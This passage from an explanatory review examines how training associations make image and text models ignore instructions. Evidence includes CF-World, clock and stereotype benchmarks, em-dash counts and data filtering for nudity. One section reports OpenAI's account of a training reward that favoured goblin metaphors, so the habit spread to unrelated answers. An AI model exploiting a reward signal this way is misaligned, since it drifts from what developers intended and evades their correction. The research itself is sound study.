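| NASA | 0.380 | 0.970 | 0.867 |
| Value sign flip, tuned for quality | 0.420 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Value sign flip, tuned for avoidance | 0.545 | 0.870 | 0.952 |

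The quality version improved avoidance with almost no downside. The stronger version avoided the excluded part in just over half the pictures, but the share that followed the main prompt fell from 98% to 87%. Some of its additional successes may therefore be pictures that no longer show a proper bicycle. The quality scores also understate the damage, because the judge tended to score high and a score below 0.9 usually meant visible degradation.

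Guo and Du checked the judge against human labels for ten prompts with two pictures each. The judge agreed with the labels on whether a picture avoided the excluded part in 85% of cases. By the human labels, the quality version of value sign flip avoided it in 55% of pictures, against 25% for the tuned version of NAG and 15% for NASA. Twenty pictures per method are too few for precise rates, but the lead is large.

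These results also help distinguish cases where the model can't leave out a part from cases where its training-data associations override the instruction to do so. NAG and value sign flip ran on the same model with the same prompts. The quality version of value sign flip succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than NAG and followed the main prompt almost as well. So in roughly a fifth of cases, the model could draw the object without its usual part but still drew the part when NAG was supposed to exclude it.

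## Prompts that contradict what usually goes together

The prompt "a snowy beach" doesn't ask the model to leave anything out. If a model draws ordinary beaches well but omits the snow, neither negation nor a general inability to draw beaches can explain the failure. Such prompts help test the last two premises of the argument for an override: that the model could have carried out the instruction, and that its errors follow the association.

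### The usual scene and its opposite

The largest test of this kind is CF-World, a set of 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives each scenario three prompts. In one scenario, the first prompt asks for a person wading in a swimming pool. The second makes the water's surface tension infinitely strong and describes the result, a person walking on top of the water. The third gives only the changed law, so the model has to infer the result. The second prompt matters most for overrides because it describes what the picture should show.

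Two models that can interpret images, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL, scored the results from 0 to 1. More than half of each score depended on whether the main subject followed the prompt, and the rest on the surroundings and image quality. The scores include partial credit, so 0.38 does not mean 38% of the pictures succeeded. If an image generator scored below 0.5 on the ordinary scene, both unusual versions received 0.

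All fourteen models did worse on the unusual scenes. These are Gemini-3-Pro's scores for eight of them:

| Model | Ordinary scene | Unusual outcome spelled out | Only the changed law stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
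| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The automatic zeros exaggerate the drop, but they can't account for all of it. Qwen-Image averaged 0.80 on ordinary scenes, so it can have scored below 0.5 on at most 40% of them. In that extreme case, its ordinary pictures of the remaining scenes would all be perfect, while its unusual versions of those scenes would average 0.63. For Nano Banana Pro, the same calculation gives at most 14% automatic zeros and an average of 0.88 for the unusual versions of the remaining scenes.

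A bigger problem is that the 0.5 rule checks the wrong ability. A model that can draw someone wading in a pool may not be able to draw someone standing on the water. Lei and colleagues ran the ten open models with five random seeds each but report only averages. If a model put the person on top of the water with one seed and in the water with the other four, it could evidently follow the instruction. A count of such scenarios would be much better evidence of overrides than the drop in the average.

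The judges are also less reliable on unusual scenes. Two people rated 1,000 of the pictures, and Gemini-3-Pro agreed with them only moderately on prompts that spelled out an unusual outcome (a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.71 for ordinary scenes). Its instructions included a warning that models often draw normal objects instead of the requested ones, which may have made it more likely to see that error. The two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of each drop.

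### Whether strong associations cause the drop

Lei and colleagues call the drop "prior lock-in". They argue that training ties objects so closely to their usual appearance that stronger associations can make a model worse at following unusual prompts. In their example, with Qwen3-VL as the judge over five runs, Qwen-Image scored slightly higher than FLUX.2-dev on ordinary scenes (0.84 vs. 0.82) but clearly lower when the prompt spelled out an unusual outcome (0.34 vs. 0.43).

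This is weak evidence. With Gemini-3-Pro as the judge, FLUX.2-dev scored higher on both kinds of scene. Of all fourteen models, the four that did best on ordinary scenes also did best on unusual ones, whichever judge scored them. A high score on ordinary scenes also doesn't show that a model has trouble drawing anything else. Testing the claim would require the models' default rates.

Lei and colleagues ran two further tests on the ten open models to look for the cause more directly. In the first, they took 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together and had Gemini-3-Pro write a common counterpart for each. Every model scored lower on the rare pairs (0.80–0.90) than on the common ones (0.92–0.99). The models still usually managed the rare combinations, and the drop of 0.07–0.15 was much smaller than the drop between ordinary and unusual scenes.

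The second test replaced the names of objects or attributes in the unusual prompts with descriptions. If a word such as "pool" triggers the usual picture, avoiding the word should help. This helped every model, but the gains ranged from 0.01 for Janus-Pro and 0.02 for Qwen-Image to 0.09 for FLUX.2-dev. Lei and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from difficulty in reasoning about rules rather than from associations with particular words.

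That conclusion seems at odds with "prior lock-in", but the two are compatible if the associations belong to whole scenes instead of single words. A description of a pool would then still carry the association with people being in the water. Difficulty with reasoning is a weak explanation for the results on prompts that state the outcome, because those prompts leave nothing to work out. The descriptions may also have helped simply by adding detail. Rewriting the ordinary prompts in the same way would have tested this.

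A separate test of rules used simple symbols to make the drawing easier. The open models scored only 0.19–0.61 even with ordinary rules, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both ordinary and altered ones. Much of the difficulty with rules therefore does not come from contradicting an association. CF-World shows convincingly that unusual outcomes are harder for models to draw, but not how much of the added difficulty comes from associations.

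### Errors in the direction of the association

Clocks allow a more precise test, because advertisements almost always show them at 10:10 and anyone can check the hands. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 20 current models for pictures of three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, 74% of the clocks showed 10:10. When it asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, 25% still showed 10:10, and only 34% of the pictures had all three clocks right. Describing the position of each hand in words did not improve this figure, which was 30%. Attaching a simple drawing of the three dials raised it to 75% in the 18 models that accepted one.

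The individual models behaved very differently:

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when no time was given | All three clocks right, times in digits | All three clocks right, with a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
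| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, gave the time in digits or described the hands. This looks like an override, since the drawing shows that the model could produce the right positions. But because the wording had no effect, the model may not have interpreted it as instructions about the hands. In an earlier trial, some models printed the requested time on the dial but left the hands at 10:10.

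Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew 10:10 by default, yet it still got no picture fully correct from text. Some models apparently have trouble turning a time into hand positions, regardless of any association with 10:10. Across all 20 models, when the time was requested in digits, 44% of the incorrect clocks showed 10:10 and most of the rest showed other wrong times. AI models read the clocks, and two of them agreed on 96% of the dials. With nine pictures per model and condition, the rows of the table are only rough estimates.

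Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, also measured how often models produce the common version of a scene instead of the rare one requested, this time in video. They wrote 400 prompts for possible but rare scenes, such as a snowy beach or a rainbow at night, and used GPT-4o to judge the videos. The rate was 37.5% for HunyuanVideo, 47% for Mochi and 52% for CogVideoX. Nobody checked these judgements against human ratings. In one example, Mochi produced nearly the same sunny beach for "a snowy beach with waves" as for a prompt that asked for the common version.

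The evidence most relevant to sexualized defaults is about stereotypes of people. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes. One left an attribute unspecified, one requested the stereotype and one requested its opposite. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it also drew a man in every picture the researchers generated for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

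They generated three pictures per prompt and grouped the scenes by how many of the open-ended pictures showed the stereotype. In scenes where all three showed it, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite, and 31% of requests for the opposite produced the stereotype instead. In scenes where none showed it, both kinds of request succeeded about 38% of the time, and only 2.8% of requests for the opposite produced the stereotype. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern, producing the stereotype for 4.1% of requests for the opposite when none of the open-ended pictures showed it and 47.6% when all three did.

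Requests for the opposite did not fail more often overall when the default was stronger. They succeeded 38% of the time in the group with no default and 54% in the group with the strongest, probably because the first group contains more attributes that are hard to draw or recognise. But with a strong default, about two-thirds of the failures showed the stereotype, compared with fewer than one in twenty when there was no default. Associations overriding instructions would produce this pattern, but the scenes differ in other ways too, and Dai and colleagues describe the result as a correlation. They also selected scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so these rates don't apply to prompts in general.

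### When the usual layout forms too early

The best evidence that a model could have followed an instruction comes from methods that get the unchanged model to follow one it had failed to follow before. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that a request for a butterfly in a bee's hive often produced a butterfly on a flower. A butterfly can sit in a hive, but the model associates butterflies with flowers, which don't belong in a hive. The paper calls this a contextual contradiction, where one part of the prompt evokes an unstated association that conflicts with another part.

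The researchers traced one such failure through the denoising steps. For "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model's early predictions of the finished picture already contained a night sky and a moon. Later steps added detail but did not turn night into day. They then used a prompt about a dog and a bird for the early steps and switched to the prompt about the wolf and the bat once the daylight scene had formed. The finished picture showed both animals at midday.

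The substitute needs roughly the right shape and position. When a rat was used in place of the bat, the layout formed with nothing in the air, and the final image showed a sitting wolf with bat wings. Switching to the real prompt too early produces the usual layout, while switching too late changes only fine details.

To automate the method, Huberman and colleagues had GPT-4o split each prompt into up to three stages and choose when to switch. GPT-4o also scored how well the pictures matched the original prompts, on a scale from 20 to 100:

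| Prompts | FLUX.1 | FLUX.1 with stages | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3 with stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoops! (500 scenes that defy common sense) | 78.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Whoops-Hard (100 of the hardest) | 44.3 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| ContraBench (40 contextual contradictions) | 57.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

The human comparison matters because GPT-4o both planned the prompts and graded the pictures. Across 24 prompts, 61 people chose the staged picture as the more accurate one in 81% of comparisons with FLUX.1 and 70% of those with Stable Diffusion 3. On simple prompts without a contradiction, the method barely changed FLUX.1's score (93.1 with stages, 93.5 without).

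The improvement shows that the original models could draw some, though not necessarily all, of the scenes they got wrong when given the full prompt. Huberman and colleagues attributed 63% of the cases their method did not fix to a badly chosen substitute and 33% to things the model struggles to draw at all, such as an empty swimming pool.

Another approach compares the unusual prompt with its common version at every step. In Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, the sampler adds a term to ordinary classifier-free guidance:

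guided prediction = ordinary guided prediction + s × (prediction for "a hairy octopus" − prediction for "an octopus")

The term exaggerates what "hairy" adds without exaggerating everything else the model associates with octopuses. The one-variable world used to explain guidance shows why this could help with the beach prompt. In that world, an instruction that halved the odds of nudity still left it in 37% of pictures at w = 7.5. Suppose the new term compares the beach prompt with and without the instruction, with s = 5. If the sampler followed its target exactly, the term would divide the odds by another 2^5, or 32, and the rate of nudity would fall to about 2%. Raising the ordinary guidance scale by 5 instead would increase the rate to about 85%.

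A language model scored the images on a scale of 0 to 100. The method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score from 80 to 93 for unusual properties and from 76.5 to 91 for unusual actions, but only from 74 to 76.5 for relations between objects. Some of this improvement probably has nothing to do with cancelling an association. The common version of the prompt worked best, but replacing it with an empty prompt or an unrelated one such as "a car" also improved on the original model. With an empty prompt, the new term only strengthens ordinary guidance. The full method also used the outline of a reference picture to keep the object's shape.

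Kang and Zwicker's method similarly removes the part of the guidance that points towards the common scene. It reduced how often Mochi drew that scene from 47% to 31%. Using the common scene as an ordinary negative prompt reduced this only to 44% and made some videos almost black, because the common scene and the requested one share most of their content, such as the sand and waves of a beach.

### Whether better models solve the problem

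In CF-World, the commercial models did much better than the open ones. When the prompt spelled out an unusual outcome, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.72 for the four commercial models and from 0.74 to about 0.33 for the ten open ones. Even the best model, Nano Banana Pro, scored 0.17 lower.

It is unclear why the closed systems lead, because outsiders can't see how they process a prompt. Part of the reason may be that they reason in words before drawing. BAGEL-CoT, a version of the open model BAGEL that reasons this way, scored 0.42 on prompts that spelled out the outcome, compared with 0.29 for BAGEL. Since these prompts already stated the outcome, the reasoning must have helped the model follow the prompt, not just work out the outcome.

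In the clock test, which covers newer models, the two versions of GPT 2.5 set every clock correctly in all 54 pictures made from times in digits, including 36 from a second platform. But their defaults were weak, which made the test easier for them. Seedream 5 Pro's results show that a model with a strong default can still follow the prompt. It set most clocks to 10:10 when no time was requested, but it followed the digits in all 27 pictures. Other current models, including Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5, failed completely on the same prompts.

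*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts, reports much lower scores. One category covers scenes that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it came last. An image in this category passes only if it meets every requirement. Nano Banana Pro passed 27.8% of the time, Seedream 5.0 Pro 24.1% and GPT-Image-2.5 23.0%. OpenAI's earlier models had improved steadily, from 7.0% for GPT-Image-1 to 10.1% for version 1.5 and 14.0% for version 2.

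These pass rates are poor evidence about associations, because the benchmark has no ordinary versions of the same scenes to compare with. GPT-Image-2.5 did even worse in most of the other categories, which test skills such as counting and perspective, and passed only 14.9% overall. Better evidence comes from having a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts, which raised GPT-Image-2.5's pass rate for scenes that contradict common sense from 23.0% to 33.0%. A different description was therefore enough for the image model to draw some of the scenes it had missed.

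Newer models can also have strong defaults. Dai and colleagues rated pictures from open-ended prompts on a scale from 0 to 5 for how strongly they showed the stereotype. GPT Image 2 had the highest average of the four models tested, at 3.49, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image. It also matched the prompts most reliably. The researchers did not test whether it followed requests for the opposite of the stereotype, so it could be like Seedream 5 Pro with the clocks, which followed explicit instructions despite a strong bias when the prompt left a choice.

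### From odd physics to ordinary clothes

CF-World excludes sexual content, and its scenes are probably harder than the beach example. Few photographs show people standing on water, so a model has to combine familiar things in a way it may never have seen. Photographs of clothed people are extremely common, and many were taken on beaches, so a model is much less likely to lack the ability to draw the woman clothed. It should fail at this far less often than at depicting impossible physics.

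Developers also treat the two kinds of association differently. They filter nudity from training data and check finished pictures for it, but have no reason to do the same for clocks at 10:10. Training on human preferences, however, may reward revealing pictures, while nothing comparable is likely to favour pictures of people wading over pictures of people walking on water. A model's score on clocks or physics therefore can't predict how often it will undress someone, even if the score is good.

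The stereotype prompts are a closer match because both versions of each scene are usually possible and the association concerns people. The same design would work for clothing, with one prompt for a woman reading on a beach, one that adds a swimsuit, and one that adds linen trousers and a long-sleeved shirt. Detecting rare failures would require many more than three pictures per prompt, though.

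## The same conflict in models that write text

Language models learn which words usually appear together, so they can also follow those patterns when an instruction asks for something else. The conflict is easier to measure in text because a program can count a forbidden word or punctuation mark exactly, whereas people and classifiers often disagree about what a picture shows.

### Completing a familiar phrase

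The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models got worse as they became larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. An item from one of them, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "heavy" and "fonder", so random guessing would be right half the time. People who checked a sample of the 936 items agreed with every intended answer. Most model families did steadily worse as they grew, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

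A larger model can fail more often even if the instruction affects it just as strongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking for "heavy" multiplies the odds of that word by 100. A small model that has learned the proverb only weakly might favor "fonder" by 5 to 1 without the instruction and "heavy" by 20 to 1 with it. A large model that favors "fonder" by 1,000 to 1 without the instruction would still favor it by 10 to 1 with it. This is the same arithmetic as for nudity on the beach, with the proverb as the default.

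Two other winning tasks worked similarly. In one, models had to copy sentences exactly, including mistakes such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models were more likely to correct the mistakes. Performance declined more steeply with size in two families whose developers had trained them further on people's judgments of their answers. In the other task, the prompt redefined π as 462 and models had to give its first digit.

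These results are dated, since GPT-4 was the newest model tested. Even at the time, the trend was not universal. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the 11 tasks recovered in large enough models. With a single worked example in the prompt, no task showed a steady decline.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against what models learn from polished training answers. One asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without paragraphs, numbers or bullet points. On English questions about unusual formatting, GPT-5 scored 73 out of 100, OpenAI's o3 scored 68 and GPT-4.1 scored 45. All three have since been replaced.

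Models that reason before answering usually did better. The reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 58 on the formatting questions, while the ordinary version scored 22. But the benchmark's overall scores mix different kinds of failure. One category consists of multiple-choice questions with no correct option, and the model is supposed to point this out without being told to. A model that picks an option anyway is wrong, but it hasn't broken an instruction. The reasoning version of Qwen3 did much worse in this category, scoring 6 against the ordinary version's 35.

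Larger Qwen3 models also tended to score higher, unlike the models in the Inverse Scaling Prize. But size doesn't always help. In *Code over Words* (2026), the larger of two Llama 3 models stuck more strongly to the usual meanings of words when a game's rules were changed in plain language. When the new rules were written in computer code, the larger model did better.

### When the operator and the user disagree

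In 2024, OpenAI's published rules for its models gave an operator's system prompt precedence over a user's conflicting request. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models from 2024 followed this order of priority.

The experiment combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as all capitals or all lowercase, and at least ten sentences or fewer than five. The system prompt contained one constraint and the user's message contained the other. Each combination was run twice, with the constraints swapped the second time, for a total of 1,200 tests. A program checked which constraint each answer met.

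| Model | Followed a single constraint | Followed the system prompt over the user | Same, with labels and a stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 10% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 14% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 20% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 43% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 47% | 71% |

The last column gives the results when the prompts labeled the constraints "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and the system prompt specified which one took priority. With these changes, Llama 3.1 70B followed the operator's constraint more than five times as often, so it could evidently have met many of the constraints it had failed to meet without them.

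Most of these failures are not evidence of an override. The user had asked for the opposite of what the operator wanted, so a model that simply obeys the latest request would fail in the same way. To look for habits, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in the user's message and gave neither priority. All six models then favored lowercase over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five. They differed on the number of words, with Qwen2.5 strongly favoring fewer than 50 and Llama 3.1 8B favoring at least 300. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always following the same constraint), many of the preferences exceeded 0.5, meaning the model followed one constraint more than three times as often as the other. The lowercase preference probably comes from the training text, most of which is lowercase.

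The first column of the table comes closer to testing an instruction against a habit, since nothing in the prompt opposes the constraint. The models failed in 9–20% of these cases, but some failures could reflect difficulty counting words or sentences. Geng and colleagues put these single constraints in the user's message, so they did not test the travel publisher's situation, where the standing instructions exclude something and the user doesn't mention it.

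### Em dashes

ChatGPT's frequent use of the em dash (the long dash) became a familiar example of this problem. Users asked it to stop, often without success, as heise online's *Sam Altman* recounts. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, the standing preferences saved in the settings. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*, a request typed into the chat might still not work. OpenAI's own statement, which heise online quotes, said only that ChatGPT was now "better" at avoiding em dashes.

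Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured the habit by asking models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. One set of prompts gave no style instructions, a second banned markdown (the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text), and a third banned both markdown and em dashes. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No style instructions | Markdown banned | Markdown and em dashes banned |
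|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Eight published essays by human authors averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 used them at a higher rate even when told to use none. In longer essays, it produced 6.97 per 1,000 words despite the ban, or about 65 in 9,331 words.

GPT-4.1's results fit the definition of an override better than most of the image examples do. The ban cut the number of em dashes by more than half, so the model took the instruction into account, and the remaining errors all followed its habit of using them. The model could also have complied, because a comma, a colon or a new sentence can replace almost any em dash.

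Some models with a strong default still followed instructions against it. Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes about as often as DeepSeek V3 when neither was told to avoid them, but used none when told not to. Seedream 5 Pro also overrode a strong default when drawing clocks. Freeburg sent the prompts through the companies' developer interfaces, without a system prompt, so the results don't test Altman's claim about custom instructions. They do show that by early 2026 some models could obey a ban in an ordinary request.

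The origin of the habit is less clear. Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them, according to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*. The program also interviewed Sean Goedecke, who suspects that models picked them up from older books that AI companies had scanned. *Jane Eyre* has about 11 dashes per 1,000 words, which is close to GPT-4.1's rate. Freeburg proposes instead that models learned from markdown-formatted text to use dashes as dividers.

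Freeburg's one comparison of a model before and after later training gives little support to any of these explanations. A version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, a much lower rate than the human authors', and the finished version produced none. The twelve models in the main test ranged from 0 to 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, which suggests that later training matters a great deal. But the companies also used different training text, which could also explain the range.

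### A habit that came from reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models developed another verbal habit, mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, a reward meant to encourage the personality had tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined.

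The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread to answers without them. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data used to train GPT-5.5, and explains that reusing a model's answers as training text can reinforce such a habit. The association therefore began with a reward and later entered the training text. Auditing the original human-written text would not have revealed its source, just as auditing LAION would not reveal an association that came from PickScore.

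OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. After employees noticed the habit in Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction against it to the system prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the ban also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This case is much closer to the publisher's situation than the tests by Geng and colleagues are, because OpenAI is using standing instructions to counter a habit that most users haven't asked for.

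OpenAI doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins with and without the instruction, so its account doesn't show how well the instruction worked. The company did publish a command that starts Codex without the instruction, which would let outsiders make the comparison. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of the training data.

### Answering from expectation instead of the picture

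Vision-language models, which take pictures as input and answer in words, can answer based on what is usual instead of what a picture shows. When asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock, they often answer "2". The conflict here is between an expectation and visual evidence, and following the instruction to count the legs requires using that evidence.

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models can detect the unusual detail at all. They used 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones, with questions about number, color, shape, direction and position. Before some questions, they showed the model up to 32 other pictures with correct answers. If the model had been unable to count legs, a few examples should not have helped much.

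With 16 examples, the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. A smaller 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. Many of the original errors therefore seem to come from expectation rather than poor vision.

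The correction was incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared five models of roughly 30 billion parameters on both kinds of picture together. With 16 examples, the best, Gemma-4, rose from 75.2% to 86.6%, and the weakest, Qwen2.5-VL, rose from 49.1% to 64.7%. In the counting task, the examples also made the two larger Qwen3-VL models 6–7 points worse on ordinary animals. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable counting, but the altered animals among the examples may also have biased the models toward unusual leg counts.

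Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, reached a similar conclusion by asking models the same question eight times. For a picture of a chair floating in the air, about seven in eight answers placed the chair on the floor, some with invented details such as legs resting on a rug, and the rest were correct. Across three models, the share of questions with at least one correct answer was 15–22 percentage points higher with eight attempts than with one. The questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses could explain part of that increase. Better evidence is that one of the models avoided many of its errors when asked to describe the relevant detail before answering.

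Ling and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on written descriptions of unusual scenes, without pictures. Its average accuracy on tests with unusual pictures rose from 66.8% to 80.4%. Since text alone produced this improvement, much of the problem probably lay in how the model chose its answer.

These errors also matter for image generation because many of the studies of image generators used vision-language models as judges. A judge that associates people with clothing could miss a topless figure, and one that associates bakeries with bread could report bread in a bakery that has none.

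### How text models differ from image generators

Developers train chat models to follow instructions, which basic diffusion training does not do. This may be why bans work better in text. All four models used fewer em dashes when told not to use them, whereas naming the unwanted thing often backfires in image generators. But training on rewards can also create habits, as it did with the goblins.

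A text model that reasons before answering can also check a draft, notice a bullet point or an em dash, and rewrite the sentence. This may explain part of Qwen3's improvement on unusual formatting. The final answer is harder to correct because the model writes it one token at a time and normally can't go back. An image system can check its work too, but it needs a model that can recognize what is actually in the picture, and a correction may mean generating much of the image again.

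Language models don't use a guidance scale by default. They choose each word from a single prediction based on the whole prompt, which corresponds to w = 1, so they don't exaggerate an association as guidance can. The closest common setting is temperature, which controls how strongly the model favors likely words. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds between two words are squared. In the invented proverb example, the small model's preference for "heavy" would grow from 20:1 to 400:1, and the large model's preference for "fonder" from 10:1 to 100:1. A lower temperature therefore makes a model more likely to follow an instruction that already outweighs the association, and less likely to follow one that doesn't.

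## Filtering the data, editing the model and checking the output

Developers of image generators can filter their training pictures, much as OpenAI filtered goblins out of its training text. They can also edit a trained model so that it stops generating something, rewrite the user's prompt, or check the finished picture and withhold it. The travel publisher rents its model, so it can normally only rewrite prompts and check pictures. It depends on the model's maker to filter the training data or edit the model.

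### Removing sexual pictures before training

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data of its 2022 image generator. The team trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep. People then labeled pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong, and the team used these labels to improve the classifiers. The team set them to catch nearly all the sexual and violent pictures, even if that meant removing many others. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures broke no rule. OpenAI accepted this loss because a developer can add pictures later, but it is hard to make a model forget what it has learned.

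To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When asked for explicit pictures, the filtered model generally produced less explicit ones. OpenAI gives no figures for this result. It also gives none for prompts that don't ask for sexual content, although preventing unrequested sexual images was one of its reasons for filtering.

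The filtered model also drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased against pictures of women.

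These counts mean that "woman" became only about 9% rarer relative to "man", which seems too little to explain the change in the pictures of chief executives. The filter may have removed a larger share of the women in business pictures than of women in general. Guidance may also have exaggerated a small difference.

OpenAI repaired much of the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence in training. Another classifier looked at equal numbers of pictures from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and estimated which dataset each had come from. The weight of a picture was

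weight = probability that it came from the unfiltered data ÷ probability that it came from the filtered data

If the classifier gave a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, pictures like it were four times as common there, so training counted it four times. With these weights, "woman" was only 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data, and "man" was 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's post lists the two words in the opposite order, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* gives them in the order that fits the earlier figures.)

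Reweighting could bring back part of the association the filter was meant to weaken. The pictures that most resemble the deleted ones get the highest weights, and these could include women in swimwear as well as women at work. OpenAI chose a weak classifier that would recognize only broad categories, which should limit this effect. OpenAI doesn't report whether the reweighted model generated more revealing pictures.

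For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad training-data filters and added narrower ones for the most explicit material. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the dataset and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. The looser filters probably also let in more mildly suggestive pictures. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced such pictures when users hadn't asked for them, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the looser filters contributed.

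### Bodies in Stable Diffusion 2 and 3

Stability AI strictly filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. It discarded pictures that LAION's classifier had given a probability above 0.1 of being unsafe. In Schramowski and colleagues' country test, average nudity fell from 35% to 12%. If the filter caused that fall, an instruction that divides the odds of nudity by ten would fail about 1.3% of the time instead of 5%. A filter can therefore make an instruction more reliable even if the model follows it no better than before.

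Users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people. When Stability AI released version 2.1 two weeks later, it acknowledged that the filter had dramatically reduced the number of people in the training data. For part of the additional training, the company raised the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98, so that the filter removed only the pictures most likely to be explicit.

An audit of LAION's classifier supports this explanation. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested it on about 11,000 web photographs supposed to be free of sexual content. With a cut-off of 0.7, it flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.66% of the pictures of men. A cut-off of 0.1 would flag at least as many, so strict filtering with this classifier would remove many ordinary photographs of clothed women, which a model needs to learn what "fully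 clothed" looks like.

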